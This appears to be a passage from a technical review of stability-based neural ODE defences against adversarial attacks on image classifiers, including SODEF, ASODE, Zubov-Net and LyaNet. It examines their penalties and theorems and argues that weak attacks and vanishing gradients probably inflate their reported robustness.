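Training replaces the conditions with penalties. For each training image, the loss is the cross-entropy plus

‖f(z(0))‖ + 0.05·exp(Σᵢ Jᵢᵢ) + 0.05·exp(Σᵢ (−|Jᵢᵢ| + Σⱼ≠ᵢ |Jᵢⱼ|)),

and the optimiser minimises the average over the training set. The conditions treat each row separately, but the penalties add all rows together before applying the exponential, so a strongly negative row can hide a positive one. Suppose f is zero at a feature where J has −10 and +1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The exponents are −9 and −11, and the two Jacobian penalties together come to about 0.000007. The second coordinate nevertheless repels nearby states, and by T = 5 a small perturbation of it would grow about 148-fold if the equation were linear.

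The exponential penalty and its gradient also become negligible while the row values are still close to zero. In a layer with 640 features, an average row value of −0.01 already makes the exponent −6.4. Because the average over images lies outside the exponential, an image with a positive sum incurs its own penalty. At an exponent of 1, however, this penalty is only 0.14, which a reduction in cross-entropy can outweigh.

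Kang and colleagues plotted the eigenvalues of J at the features of a trained SODEF. All of them had negative real parts, while many of the eigenvalues for a plain neural ODE did not. The penalties therefore had the intended effect on the eigenvalues at these features, but Kang and colleagues do not report whether the rows of J were diagonally dominant, which would be a stronger result.

### When features fill a region

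Lemma 3 in the SODEF paper shows that if the features fill an open region, no continuous f can make almost all of them attracting equilibrium points. If f is zero at almost every point of the region, continuity makes it zero throughout, so its Jacobian J is also zero there and no point attracts its neighbours.

In Theorem 4, Kang and colleagues assume that the features of different classes occupy separate sets and that no class has uniformly distributed features. Then, for every ε > 0, some f satisfies all three averaged conditions and can also have at least one attracting equilibrium point among the features of each class. The proof chooses a point z_l for each class l and sets f(z) = −β(z − z_l) on that class's features. The Jacobian J is then −β times the identity, which is diagonally dominant with a negative diagonal for any β > 0, and a small enough β brings the average of ‖f‖ below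 ε.

This f may protect very little. Distances within a class shrink by a factor of exp(−βT), and a smaller ε requires a smaller β. If the features lie at an average distance of 1 from z_l and ε = 0.05, β must be below 0.05, so a perturbation loses at most 22% of its length by T = 5. As ε approaches zero, the layer approaches the identity map. Kang and colleagues criticised TisODE because the identity map satisfies its constraint without removing any perturbation. Their theorem shows that the conditions are consistent, but it gives no lower limit on the rate of attraction. Any strong attraction must come from the cross-entropy term during training.

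### SODEF's measured robustness

For the main experiments, Kang and colleagues attached SODEF to pretrained extractors and trained the whole network on clean images with T = 5. The table gives robust accuracy (%) under FGSM and then PGD, both in the l∞ norm. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. On each dataset, the four networks' clean accuracies are within 0.3 percentage points of one another.

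| Dataset, perturbation | No ODE layer | Plain neural ODE | TisODE | SODEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 10.03 / 0.31 | 29.6 / 1.56 | 36.70 / 1.82 | 63.36 / 45.25 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 47.31 / 3.09 | 45.23 / 3.21 | 43.28 / 3.80 | 68.05 / 55.59 |
| CIFAR-100, 0.1 | 25.32 / 2.39 | 29.50 / 3.36 | 31.90 / 6.82 | 37.67 / 22.35 |

On CIFAR-10, SODEF kept 55.59% accuracy under PGD, against 3.21% for a plain neural ODE. PGD took 20 steps of size 0.1, and each step used the whole perturbation budget. Such an attack, if it starts from the clean image, can change a pixel value only by −0.1, 0 or +0.1, apart from clipping, and cannot try values in between. It is also unclear whether the 0.1 refers to normalised pixel values, because Kang and colleagues normalised the CIFAR images and specify unnormalised pixels only for AutoAttack. If it does, the budget is about 5 of the 255 brightness levels,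 less than the usual 8. Otherwise it is about 25 levels.

The paper's figures for TisODE are inconsistent. The text gives its accuracy under PGD as 1.23% on MNIST and 3.44% on CIFAR-100, but the tables give 1.82% and 6.82%. The claimed improvement of 52.54 points on CIFAR-10 implies 3.05% for TisODE, not the 3.80% in the table. If the tables are right, the claimed gains over TisODE are 0.6 to 3.4 points too large, which hardly matters next to gains of 15 to 52 points. In another table, accuracy under PGD is 45.25% with the fixed readout and 34.9% with a trainable one. The table's title refers to MNIST, and the fixed readout's accuracies under attack match the MNIST results, but the clean accuracy and perturbation size match CIFAR-10.

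An ablation on CIFAR-10 with a smaller ResNet-18 extractor helps show where the robustness comes from. It uses a linear f, f(z) = −CCᵀz. When C is invertible, the origin is the only equilibrium point, so all classes share it. The ODE layer and the readout together are equivalent to one linear readout. This network kept 29.2% accuracy under PGD, although it has no separate attractors for the classes.

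| ODE layer | Readout | Clean | PGD, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable linear | Fixed V | 91.5 | 29.2 |
| Stable linear | Random orthogonal | 91.1 | 24.7 |
| Stable linear | Trainable | 91.3 | 5.6 |
| Unconstrained linear | Fixed V | 91.9 | 18.8 |
| None | Fixed V | 91.5 | 20.5 |
| None | Trainable | 93.6 | 2.6 |

The fixed readout accounts for about 18 points without an ODE layer, and the stable layer adds about 9 more. A random orthogonal readout does nearly as well as V, as the small difference in their angles suggests. The gains in this experiment must come from a difference that training produced in the extractor, or from PGD working less well on these networks, because separate basins cannot explain any of them. The full SODEF has a nonlinear f, so it may also gain something from basins.

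Kang and colleagues also tested the nonlinear layer apart from the extractor by applying FGSM directly to the features. At a perturbation of 0.5, SODEF kept 59.9% accuracy, a plain neural ODE 18.5%, and a network with no ODE layer almost none. Unlike SONet, SODEF does not need adaptive steps for its robustness to FGSM. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 68% and 71% with all five solvers tested, including Euler with a fixed step of 0.05. But strong contraction can make gradients too small to be useful with any solver, so this result rules out only adaptive steps as a cause of obfuscated gradients.

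### SODEF under AutoAttack

To test SODEF on features that were already robust, Kang and colleagues froze a wide ResNet trained with TRADES, removed its last layer and added SODEF. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent.

| Attack | TRADES, l∞ 8/255 | With SODEF | TRADES, l2 0.5 | With SODEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.48 | 85.18 | 85.48 | 85.18 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 56.08 | 70.90 | 61.74 | 74.35 |
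| APGD, targeted DLR | 53.70 | 64.15 | 59.22 | 68.55 |
| FAB | 54.18 | 82.92 | 60.31 | 83.15 |
| Square | 59.12 | 62.21 | 72.65 | 76.02 |
| AutoAttack | 53.69 | 57.76 | 59.42 | 67.75 |

Under the l∞ budget, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 53.69% to 57.76%, a much smaller gain than under PGD in the earlier tests, and even this gain is doubtful. For the TRADES network, accuracy under the strongest single attack is within 0.01 points of accuracy under the full ensemble. With SODEF, accuracy is 4.45 points lower under the ensemble than under the strongest single attack, so each attack misses images that another one breaks. The strongest single attack is Square, which uses no gradients, and FAB finds almost no adversarial examples. These patterns suggest obfuscated gradients, and Croce and colleagues later re-evaluated the combination of TRADES and SODEF with transferred examples.

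The robust accuracy of a naturally trained SODEF is suspiciously high. On CIFAR-100, under AutoAttack with an l2 budget of 0.5 and T = 10, it kept 79.10% accuracy, against 0% without an ODE layer, 1.33% for a plain neural ODE and 4.06% for TisODE. SODEF on TRADES features kept only 67.75% under the same budget on CIFAR-10, which has a tenth as many classes. If both figures were accurate, natural training would beat adversarial training on a harder task. The 79.10% also depends on the long integration time, since Kang and colleagues found almost no robustness at short ones.

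### Clean images as equilibrium points

A stable ODE layer cannot correct a feature that is already in the wrong basin of attraction. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks via Neural Dynamic System* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2022) therefore moves the ODE layer in front of the rest of the network. Its model, ASODE, runs a differential equation on the image. Each clean image is supposed to be an attracting equilibrium point, so that the flow removes the perturbation before classification.

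In ASODE, the equation dz/dt = h(z, t) also changes with time, and negative eigenvalues at every moment do not guarantee stability for such equations. Li and colleagues prove stability when the equation changes slowly enough. If all the equations obtained by freezing t decay at a rate δ, the proof's limit on the speed of change is always below δ². In the earlier rotating example, whose solutions grew despite negative eigenvalues, δ is 0.25, so the limit is below 0.0625. The matrix changes at a rate of 1.5, which exceeds the limit.

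Li and colleagues first train the ODE layer for 50 epochs to map each clean image and slightly perturbed copies of it to the clean image, with penalties on h at the clean image, on its rate of change and on the Jacobian. They then freeze this layer and train the classifier for 100 epochs.

Li and colleagues assume that every clean image lies in a small ball of other clean images with the same label. If every image in the ball is an equilibrium point, h is zero throughout the ball, and no image in it can attract its neighbours. This is the obstacle in Lemma 3, and it means that the main theorem's premise, that all clean images are attracting equilibrium points, cannot hold under their assumptions. In addition, two terms in the printed loss do not depend on the sign of the Jacobian's diagonal entries. The term exp(−Σᵢ |Jᵢᵢ|) is equally small whether these entries are +10 or −10, and the dominance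 penalty ignores their sign too. Only the term that returns perturbed copies to the clean image discourages expansion.

Under PGD, ASODE kept 46.85% accuracy on MNIST at a perturbation of 0.3 and 57.35% on CIFAR-10, 1.60 and 1.76 points above SODEF. The CIFAR-10 comparison is unreliable because the paper gives a perturbation of 0.031, but its SODEF figures (95.00%, 68.05% and 55.59%) are identical to those that Kang and colleagues reported at 0.1. The main results cover only FGSM and PGD and have no error bars, so they do not establish that ASODE is more robust than SODEF.

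### Detecting unfamiliar images

Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) applied SODEF's loss to out-of-distribution detection in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*. A detector scores how likely each image is to come from outside the training classes. An attacker raises the scores of familiar images and lowers those of unfamiliar ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%, and a successful attack can reduce it to zero.

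Mirzaei and Mathis's method, AROS, starts from an adversarially trained classifier. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and samples low-probability points to serve as artificial unfamiliar features. An ODE layer and a two-class readout with perpendicular weight vectors then learn to separate real features from artificial ones. They say that this readout maximises the distance between the two kinds of equilibrium point, but SODEF's formula gives a cosine of −1 for two classes, so opposite vectors would be further apart than perpendicular ones.

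AROS had an AUROC of 88.2% without attack, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data. Its AUROC was 80.1% under PGD with 1,000 steps at 8/255, 78.9% under AutoAttack and 76.4% under Adaptive AutoAttack. Despite its name, Adaptive AutoAttack is a general-purpose attack that was not designed for this detector. The best earlier detector in the comparison fell to 37.8%, 35.9% and 32.3% under the same attacks. Detectors built on SODEF classifiers reached up to 65.3% under PGD, and those built on ASODE up to 56.3%.

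In the ablation, most of this robustness depended on the stability loss. Replacing it with ordinary cross-entropy, while keeping the same adversarially trained extractor, artificial features and readout, lowered the AUROC under PGD from 80.1% to 17.6%. Without adversarial training of the extractor, the full loss still gave 56.7%. A 62-point gain from a small layer on the same extractor is far larger than the 4 points that SODEF added to TRADES features under AutoAttack. Adversarial images for the cross-entropy detector would be a natural transfer attack on the full one, since both use the same features. This attack would help show whether the stability loss moved the boundary or only weakened the gradients.

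The printed loss contains exp(−Σᵢ Jᵢᵢ), with the opposite sign to SODEF's. Minimising this term increases the diagonal entries of J, which works against stability. The sign may be a misprint, but if the experiments used it, stability cannot explain the results.

### Lyapunov functions as the classifier

Luo and colleagues object to pulling each perturbed input back towards its own clean version. Their model, Zubov-Net, instead uses the regions of attraction directly as the classifier. For each class i, a network convex in the state computes a function Vᵢ(z) that is zero at the equilibrium point cᵢ and positive elsewhere. The function Wᵢ = 1 − exp(−Vᵢ) rescales Vᵢ to lie between 0 and 1. The model gives class i a probability proportional to 1/Wᵢ − α, where α is a constant below 1, so it predicts the class with the smallest Wᵢ. The points cᵢ come from the same equal-angle construction as SODEF's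 readout.

An ordinary Lyapunov function only has to decrease along solutions, which identifies part of a basin of attraction. Zubov's theorem replaces the inequality with an equation,

dW/dt = −Φ(z)·(1 − W),

where Φ is positive away from the equilibrium point. If a suitable W satisfies it, the set where W < 1 is exactly the basin. Luo and colleagues add the squared error in this equation to the loss, evaluating it along the training trajectories and at nearby states where a short gradient search finds larger errors. Another term raises the values of the other classes' functions on the boundary of each class region, to keep the regions apart.

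The propositions of Luo and colleagues, including the one that gives a certified radius for each image, assume that the error is zero everywhere for every class. This is impossible with more than one class, because each Vᵢ is finite, so Wᵢ is below 1 at every state and the theorem would make the basin of every class the whole feature space. Training can make the error small along the trajectories of each class, but the propositions do not cover small errors, which they list as future work.

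The comparison used CIFAR-10, with the same ResNet-18 extractor and natural training for every design. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent at l∞ budgets of 8/255 and 16/255. PGD and Jitter, which uses a different loss, each ran for ten steps.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91.11 | 39.66 / 30.99 | 52.48 / 51.97 | 18.30 / 6.90 |
| Plain neural ODE | 91.45 | 40.95 / 32.37 | 52.79 / 52.23 | 18.32 / 7.02 |
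| SODEF | 90.19 | 47.54 / 40.88 | 57.36 / 57.15 | 29.95 / 20.02 |
| Zubov-Net | 91.29 | 56.83 / 53.77 | 59.94 / 59.37 | 44.87 / 37.78 |

Zubov-Net leads under every attack in the table, but the ResNet-18 row shows that PGD did not work properly. An undefended network trained on clean images should have almost no robust accuracy at 8/255, yet this one had 52.48% accuracy under PGD. Doubling the budget made almost no difference, and single-step FGSM lowered accuracy more than PGD did. The same failure probably affects the other rows. Under these attacks, SODEF's lead over a plain neural ODE is 4.6 points, compared with 52 points in the tests by Kang and colleagues.

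Stronger attacks removed most of Zubov-Net's advantage. At 16/255, its accuracy was 59.37% under PGD, 24.91% under the Square Attack and 6.84% under AutoAttack. When Luo and colleagues combined Zubov-Net with TRADES, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 25.81%, compared with 25.13% for the best adversarially trained network without Zubov-Net.

Their ablations give little support to the idea that faster convergence improves robustness. They replaced Zubov's equation with an inequality that allows faster decrease, which doubled the average rate at which W fell along trajectories. Clean accuracy dropped from 90.74% to 89.81%, and average accuracy over ten kinds of noise and attack dropped from 65.72% to 64.33%. Increasing T from 1 to 5 lowered the average for the full model from 67.05% to 65.26%, although longer integration brings states closer to their equilibrium points. Half of the ten perturbations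 are the gradient attacks that failed on the undefended network, so differences this small are weak evidence for or against the idea.

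## Training with a Lyapunov loss

*LyaNet* (Jimenez Rodriguez, Ames and Yue, 2022) uses the classifier's ordinary training loss as a Lyapunov function. It trains the equation so that the loss for the correct class keeps falling while the equation runs, without assigning equilibrium points to classes or restricting the weights. Zubov-Net, which followed three years later, builds its classifier from Lyapunov functions.

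### The loss as a Lyapunov function

In SODEF and the contractive designs, the image determines the starting state. In LyaNet the state η starts at 0 for every image, and the image x enters the equation itself:

dη/dt = f(η, x, t), for t from 0 to 1.

A ResNet-18 turns the image into parameters of the dynamics f, and the state has one coordinate per class. Each image therefore has its own flow, which only has to lead to one class and does not need ten attractors. The ResNet's mapping from images to flows determines the boundary between classes.

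Let V_y(η) be the cross-entropy loss of the prediction that the readout makes from state η when the correct class is y. LyaNet penalises

max{0, ∇V_y(η)·f(η, x, t) + κV_y(η)}

at sampled states and times. The product ∇V_y·f is the rate at which V_y changes along the solution, so the penalty is zero exactly when V_y falls at a rate of at least κV_y. With ten classes and equal logits, the loss at state 0 is ln 10, or about 2.30. If κ = 1, the loss must fall at a rate of at least 2.30 there, and a rate of 1.5 incurs a penalty of 0.80.

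The state need not converge under a Lyapunov loss. Cross-entropy reaches zero only when the correct logit is infinitely far ahead, and when the loss is small, an exponential decrease at rate κ means that the correct logit's lead grows by about κ per unit of time. For their proofs, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues cut the loss off at a tiny positive value so that it can reach zero. They also claim that V_y then lies between two multiples of the distance to one best state. This is false in general because the truncated loss can be zero on a whole region, but their bounds on the loss need only the inequality for its rate of change.

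### Two training algorithms

The first algorithm, Monte Carlo training, randomly samples states from a cube around the origin and times between 0 and 1, then reduces the average penalty at those points. Checking the inequality at a point takes only V_y, its gradient and f at that point, so training needs no ODE solver and can process all samples in parallel. The model still needs the solver at test time. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues found 500 samples per image enough for a state with 100 coordinates.

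They choose the cube so that the loss is exp(−κ) at the corner that most favours the correct class. For κ = 1 and ten classes, the coordinates then run from about −1.5 to 1.5. Every solution starts at the cube's centre, but most of the volume lies far from it. In ten dimensions, the inner cube of half the width holds only 0.1% of the volume, and in 100 dimensions uniform samples almost never land there. For high-dimensional states, they therefore draw the distance from the centre uniformly and then pick a random direction.

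The sampled penalty is not in general an upper bound on the average penalty along the solutions, although the paper presents it as one. In ten dimensions, a violation of 1 throughout the inner cube adds only 0.001 to a uniform average, even though every solution passes through that cube. The penalty is guaranteed to be zero along solutions that stay inside the sampled cube only if it is zero at every point of that cube.

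The second algorithm, path-integral training, is for networks whose state has hundreds of thousands of coordinates. It solves the equation for each training image, records the state at evenly spaced times t₁, t₂, … and penalises

max{0, V_y(η(t_j)) + (κ − 1)·V_y(η(t_{j−1}))}.

Here κ has a different meaning, because the condition requires the loss to shrink by a factor of 1 − κ at every step, however short the step. With κ = 0.5 and ten steps, the loss must fall about a thousandfold, whereas the continuous condition with the same κ would let it end at 61% of its starting value. With κ = 1, the penalty is the sum of the classification losses at all recorded times, so path-integral training pushes the network to classify correctly as early as possible.

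### Theorem 2: the loss falls exponentially

Theorem 2 assumes that the average penalty along the solutions of the training images is exactly zero. Then, for every training image,

V_y(η(t)) ≤ exp(−κt)·V_y(η(0)).

This follows from integrating the inequality. The guarantee is weak for small κ. With κ = 1 and ten classes, the loss may end as high as 0.85, which leaves the correct class a probability of 43%, so another class could have more. The label is always right when the correct class has a probability above one half, which means a loss below ln 2 ≈ 0.69. To guarantee this, κ must exceed 1.2 for ten classes and 1.9 for 100. A readout that favoured some classes at state 0 would start the others with a higher loss.

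Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues do not report the κ they used, but they tested convergence by stopping the integration early on 512 correctly classified CIFAR-100 test images. The loss fell much faster in networks trained with LyaNet than in the same networks with ordinary training, so the penalty had its intended effect on clean images.

### Theorem 3: a condition for a safe label

The adversarial guarantee comes from treating the attack as a constant disturbance of the flow. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of V_y with respect to the state, multiplied by that of f with respect to the image. Changing the image by at most ε then changes the rate dV_y/dt by at most Lε, which gives

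dV_y/dt ≤ −κV_y + Lε.

Integrating from 0 to 1 bounds the final loss by exp(−κ)·V_y(η(0)) + (Lε/κ)(1 − exp(−κ)). If δ is a number no smaller than the first term, the label is safe as long as

δ ≤ ln 2 − (Lε/κ)(1 − exp(−κ)).

For κ = 1, δ = 0.2 and the usual l∞ budget of ε = 8/255, the right-hand side is at least 0.2 only if L is below about 25, with image changes measured in the l∞ norm. The same budget allows a Euclidean change of 1.74, so a Lipschitz constant for Euclidean changes would have to be below 0.45. The paper reports no value of L, and f depends on the image through a ResNet-18, whose Lipschitz constant can be very large.

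The values κ = 1 and δ = 0.2 also cannot occur together in a ten-class LyaNet that starts with equal logits. The theorem requires δ ≥ exp(−κ)·ln 10, which is 0.85 for κ = 1 and exceeds ln 2. To reach δ = 0.2, κ must be at least 2.44, and L may then be as large as 42. But multiplying f by a constant to raise κ raises L by the same factor, and the condition can hold only if L/κ is below ln 2/ε, which is 22 at ε = 8/255. Faster convergence therefore helps only if the flow's sensitivity to the image grows by a smaller factor than κ.

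The training penalty does not control that sensitivity. Suppose that an image is a single number x, with a training image of class A at 0.5 and one of class B at −0.5. Let the state be the logit of A minus the logit of B, and let

dη/dt = 2.5·u(x),

where u(x) is 200(x − 0.49), cut off at −1 and 1. Both training images satisfy the Lyapunov condition with κ = 1, the first at every state above −2 and the second at every state below 2. Both end with a probability of 92% for the correct class. Yet moving the first image from 0.5 to 0.48 reverses the flow and gives the wrong class 92%. Replacing u by 2x with the same cut-offs also gives zero penalty, but now the attacker has to move either image by 0.5. The values of L are 500 and 5, so Theorem 3 guarantees a radius of 0.0014 for the first flow and 0.14 for the second. The theorem distinguishes the two, while the training loss does not.

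### What must hold at a test image

Theorem 3 applies to a test image only if L is valid and the Lyapunov inequality holds for that image's own flow. The inequality must hold along the solution for the *attacked* image as well as the clean one, because the proof uses it at the states the attacked solution visits. Zero penalty on clean solutions, the premise of Theorem 2, is therefore not enough. *FxTS-Net* (Luo, Zou and colleagues, 2024) points out the same weakness in its own loss, which also averages over clean solutions. A small change to the image can move the solution outside the region where training enforced the condition.

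Monte Carlo training covers more of the state space, but it checks only finitely many points, and only for the training images. Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) warn in *FI-ODE*, a later paper by an overlapping team, that uniform sampling may need intractably many samples and that zero loss on a finite sample does not guarantee zero loss at the points in between.

If the inequality fails by at most r, so that dV_y/dt ≤ −κV_y + r on the clean image's flow, the proof still works with Lε + r in place of Lε. With κ = 2.44 and δ = 0.2, Lε + r may not exceed 1.3, so a larger violation reduces the size of attack the proof can cover. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues leave approximate minimisation and generalisation to future work, and they did not compute the guarantee for any image.

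### The measured robustness

The experiments compare a ResNet-18, a neural ODE with ordinary training, and the same neural ODE trained with Monte Carlo LyaNet. They also compare ordinary and path-integral training on a much larger "continuous-in-depth" network, a ResNet-like design whose layers form a continuum. Each cell gives percentage accuracy without attack, under an l∞ attack at 8/255, and under an l2 attack at 127/255 (about 0.5).

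| Network | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91.83 / 15.45 / 66.31 | 80.27 / 23.56 / 59.94 | 58.93 / 8.92 / 16.28 |
| Neural ODE | 91.34 / 22.10 / 70.15 | 81.50 / 24.30 / 61.09 | 58.43 / 7.23 / 18.30 |
| LyaNet, Monte Carlo | 92.10 / 53.67 / 74.86 | 82.78 / 41.03 / 61.75 | 58.93 / 8.92 / 18.09 |
| Continuous-in-depth | 92.33 / 8.15 / 54.13 | 86.88 / 11.21 / 58.47 | 64.04 / 2.88 / 19.66 |
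| LyaNet, path-integral | 92.82 / 6.04 / 53.46 | 87.01 / 8.97 / 60.18 | 64.19 / 2.23 / 21.32 |

On CIFAR-10, LyaNet kept 41.0% accuracy under the l∞ attack, against 24.3% for the neural ODE and 23.6% for the ResNet-18. Its clean accuracy was also slightly higher. Under the l2 attack, its lead over the neural ODE was smaller, with 61.8% accuracy against 61.1%.

Path-integral training lowered l∞ accuracy on all three datasets and raised l2 accuracy by less than 2 points on two of them. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the coarse time steps broke the continuous condition. Training only along clean solutions could explain the result equally well, because the penalty is then never applied to the states that an attack reaches.

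On CIFAR-100, Monte Carlo LyaNet and the ResNet-18 have the same clean accuracy and the same l∞ accuracy to two decimals. A copying error is more likely than chance agreement on both figures. The paper attributes the lack of improvement to the larger state, but it is doubtful that there is a real result to explain.

The only attack was PGD with ten steps of 2/255. As in the Zubov-Net comparison, the undefended ResNet-18 scored suspiciously high, at 23.6%, which suggests that the attack was weak. For comparison, a small undefended convolutional network in *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (2022) kept 24.3% on CIFAR-10 at the same budget under single-step FGSM.

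The l2 attack may have been even weaker. If it used the same step size, its ten steps moved the input at most 20/255, less than a sixth of the permitted radius. A random starting point would add some distance, but mostly in harmless directions. The similar l2 figures for all the CIFAR-10 networks may therefore apply to a much smaller radius than the one in the table.

The caption says that the "robustness results are trained with PGD", but it probably should say "tested with PGD". The original wording could mean that all the networks were adversarially trained, which would make 23.6% a poor result for adversarial training, not a sign of a weak attack. The text contradicts this reading, because it describes LyaNet's gains as arising without any explicit training against attacks.

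The paper also offers visual evidence from a two-dimensional problem in which one class surrounds the other. LyaNet's predicted probabilities changed gradually between the classes, while an ordinary network's and a neural ODE's changed abruptly. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues relate this uncertainty to robustness. But the boundary may not have moved, as with the wider undecided band of Kuehn and Wöhrer. The bounded cube alone would soften the transition by limiting how confident predictions can become.

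### Later tests of LyaNet

Luo's group, which had no part in LyaNet, has tested it twice as a baseline for its own designs, using its public code. The first test accompanied FxTS-Net, which replaces LyaNet's condition with a stricter one:

dV/dt ≤ −α₁V^(1+1/μ) − α₂V^(1−1/μ).

Here V is half the squared distance to a low-loss state h*, found during training with a few gradient steps. Under this condition V reaches zero within a time μπ/(2√(α₁α₂)) from any starting state. For the chosen μ = 2, α₁ = 10 and α₂ = 1, that time is 0.99, just inside the integration interval. Training also applies the loss along solutions with randomly perturbed features. The exact condition conflicts with the paper's assumption that f is Lipschitz. Near h*, the last term requires the state to approach h* faster than any Lipschitz f that is zero at h* allows, and an f that is not zero there pushes some nearby states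 away.

The second test is in the Zubov-Net paper by Luo and colleagues. The table gives the percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 in both tests. VNI is a transfer attack, which here used an ordinary ResNet-18 and a neural ODE as surrogates.

| Attack | ResNet-18, 2024 | LyaNet, 2024 | ResNet-18, 2025 | LyaNet, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.65 | 82.47 | 91.11 | 88.34 |
| FGSM, 16/255 | 39.55 | 48.97 | 30.99 | 48.08 |
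| PGD, 8/255 | 62.42 | 61.70 | 52.48 | 55.23 |
| PGD, 16/255 | 61.73 | 60.72 | 51.97 | 55.16 |
| APGD, 16/255 | 57.83 | 57.37 | 50.23 | 52.37 |
| VNI, 16/255 | – | – | – | 22.87 |
| Square, 16/255 | – | – | – | 16.15 |
| AutoAttack, 16/255 | – | – | – | 4.32 |

Neither test reproduced the 17-point gain under PGD. LyaNet was slightly below the ResNet-18 in the 2024 test and about 3 points above it in the 2025 test. These comparisons mean little because PGD failed in the 2024 test, as it did in the Zubov-Net paper. It failed even on the undefended ResNet-18, so the ODE layer cannot be the cause. A shared fault in the evaluation code is possible, but neither paper examines that possibility.

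FxTS-Net's reported gains over LyaNet come from tests with the same attacks. Its accuracy was 61.67% under FGSM at 16/255, compared with 48.97% for LyaNet, but its lead under PGD was only 2 percentage points.

The last three rows of the table are more informative. The Square Attack and VNI don't use LyaNet's gradients, yet each reduced its accuracy by over 30 points more than PGD did. AutoAttack reduced it to 4.32%, while the adversarially trained networks in the comparison kept between 12% and 25% at the same budget. The 2025 paper gives no AutoAttack result for the undefended ResNet-18, so it is unclear whether any of the 4.32% comes from the Lyapunov loss.

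All the strong attacks used a budget of 16/255, twice that of the original experiment, on a different network whose clean accuracy was 5.6 points higher. Robust accuracy at 8/255 could be considerably higher than 4.32%. At 8/255, where Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues reported 41.0%, neither test ran AutoAttack or any other attack that does not depend on LyaNet's own gradients.

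## Stronger attacks on equilibrium-point classifiers

A gradient attack works only if small changes to the classifier's input measurably change its output. All states well inside an attractor's basin end at almost the same point, so the attacker's gradient shrinks even if the solver makes no error. Using fixed time steps ended SONet's apparent robustness to PGD, but it does not solve this problem.

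### How an attractor flattens the gradient

In the two-attractor equation dz/dt = z − z³, the final state depends on a positive start z₀ with the slope

dz(T)/dz₀ = z₀⁻³·exp(−2T)·[1 + (z₀⁻² − 1)·exp(−2T)]^(−3/2).

At z₀ = 0.8, this slope is 0.24 for T = 1, 8.9 × 10⁻⁵ for T = 5 and 4 × 10⁻⁹ for T = 10. The class boundary stays at 0, so the attacker has to move the state by 0.8 in every case. Increasing T from 1 to 10 makes the gradient about 60 million times smaller without changing the classifier's robustness.

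The slope of the final state with respect to z₀ is large only near the boundary. At z₀ = 0 it equals exp(T), about 22,000 for T = 10, and the final state rises from −0.9 to 0.9 as z₀ crosses a band 0.0002 wide. The slope is almost zero for an attack that starts well outside this band.

In one dimension and with exact arithmetic, the sign of this gradient would still lead PGD in the right direction. But neural networks usually run in single precision, which has no numbers between about 0.99999994 and 1. At T = 10, every start above 0.2 gives a final state that rounds to exactly 1. The Square Attack, which compares scores, would get the same score for all these starts. The adjoint method can still represent a gradient of 0.000000004, but a solver tolerance of 0.001 permits errors 250,000 times as large.

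When the state has more than one dimension, even an exact gradient can point PGD in an ineffective direction. For example, a classifier might have a state (z, w) with dz/dt = z − z³ and dw/dt = −w/2, and predict by the sign of z(T) + 0.01·w(T). At T = 10, z(T) is close to 1 or −1, so w has almost no effect on the label. But for a start at z = 0.8 and w = 0, the slope of the score is 4 × 10⁻⁹ in z and 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ in w. If a pixel affects both coordinates about equally, w determines the sign of its gradient, and PGD uses its perturbation budget on a change that has almost no effect on the label. At T = 1, the slopes are 0.24 in z and 0.006 in w, so the same attack moves toward the decision boundary. An adversarial image found this way is also misclassified at T = 10, because the boundary is almost the same at both times.

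### SODEF and the integration time

Kang and colleagues measured how T affects naturally trained SODEF networks under attacks with an l2 budget of 0.5. They trained the extractor along with the ODE layer, so each value of T probably has its own network. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| T | CIFAR-100, clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack |
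|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.00 | 17.20 | 21.02 | 86.33 | 84.67 | 2.00 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 88.15 | 21.05 | 22.00 | 86.36 | 87.05 | 4.87 | 3.34 |
| 6 | 88.00 | 23.67 | 26.00 | 87.70 | 87.20 | 4.33 | 4.52 |
| 7 | 87.92 | 69.67 | 63.30 | 87.67 | 86.90 | 30.66 | 24.22 |
| 8 | 88.00 | 85.33 | 86.90 | 86.55 | 86.33 | 78.80 | 80.16 |
| 10 | 88.10 | 86.88 | 86.54 | 85.93 | 86.75 | 79.10 | 82.81 |

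On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 4.87% at T = 5 to 79.10% at T = 10, and nearly all of the increase came between T = 6 and T = 8. Clean accuracy did not change. Kang and colleagues take this as support for their theory, which requires a large enough T.

A longer integration time T can bring a real gain in robustness. In the two-attractor equation with the readout threshold at 0.5, the effective boundary lies at 0.21 for T = 1, 0.0039 for T = 5 and 0.00003 for T = 10, so most of the gain comes early. SODEF instead gained almost nothing up to T = 6 and then nearly everything within two time units. Vanishing gradients would explain this better than a real gain would, since a gradient attack fails rather suddenly once solver error exceeds the gradient. In the two-attractor equation, the gradient at an input of 0.8 shrinks about 55-fold between T = 6 and T = 8. Kang and colleagues did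 not publish the size of SODEF's gradients, so this explanation is an inference.

At T = 10, APGD left about 87% accuracy with or without a margin loss. A margin loss helps when the softmax saturates, but not when the state entering the readout has stopped responding to the image. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under FAB equalled clean accuracy to two decimals at every T from 5 upwards, so FAB found no adversarial examples, even though AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 3.34% at T = 5.

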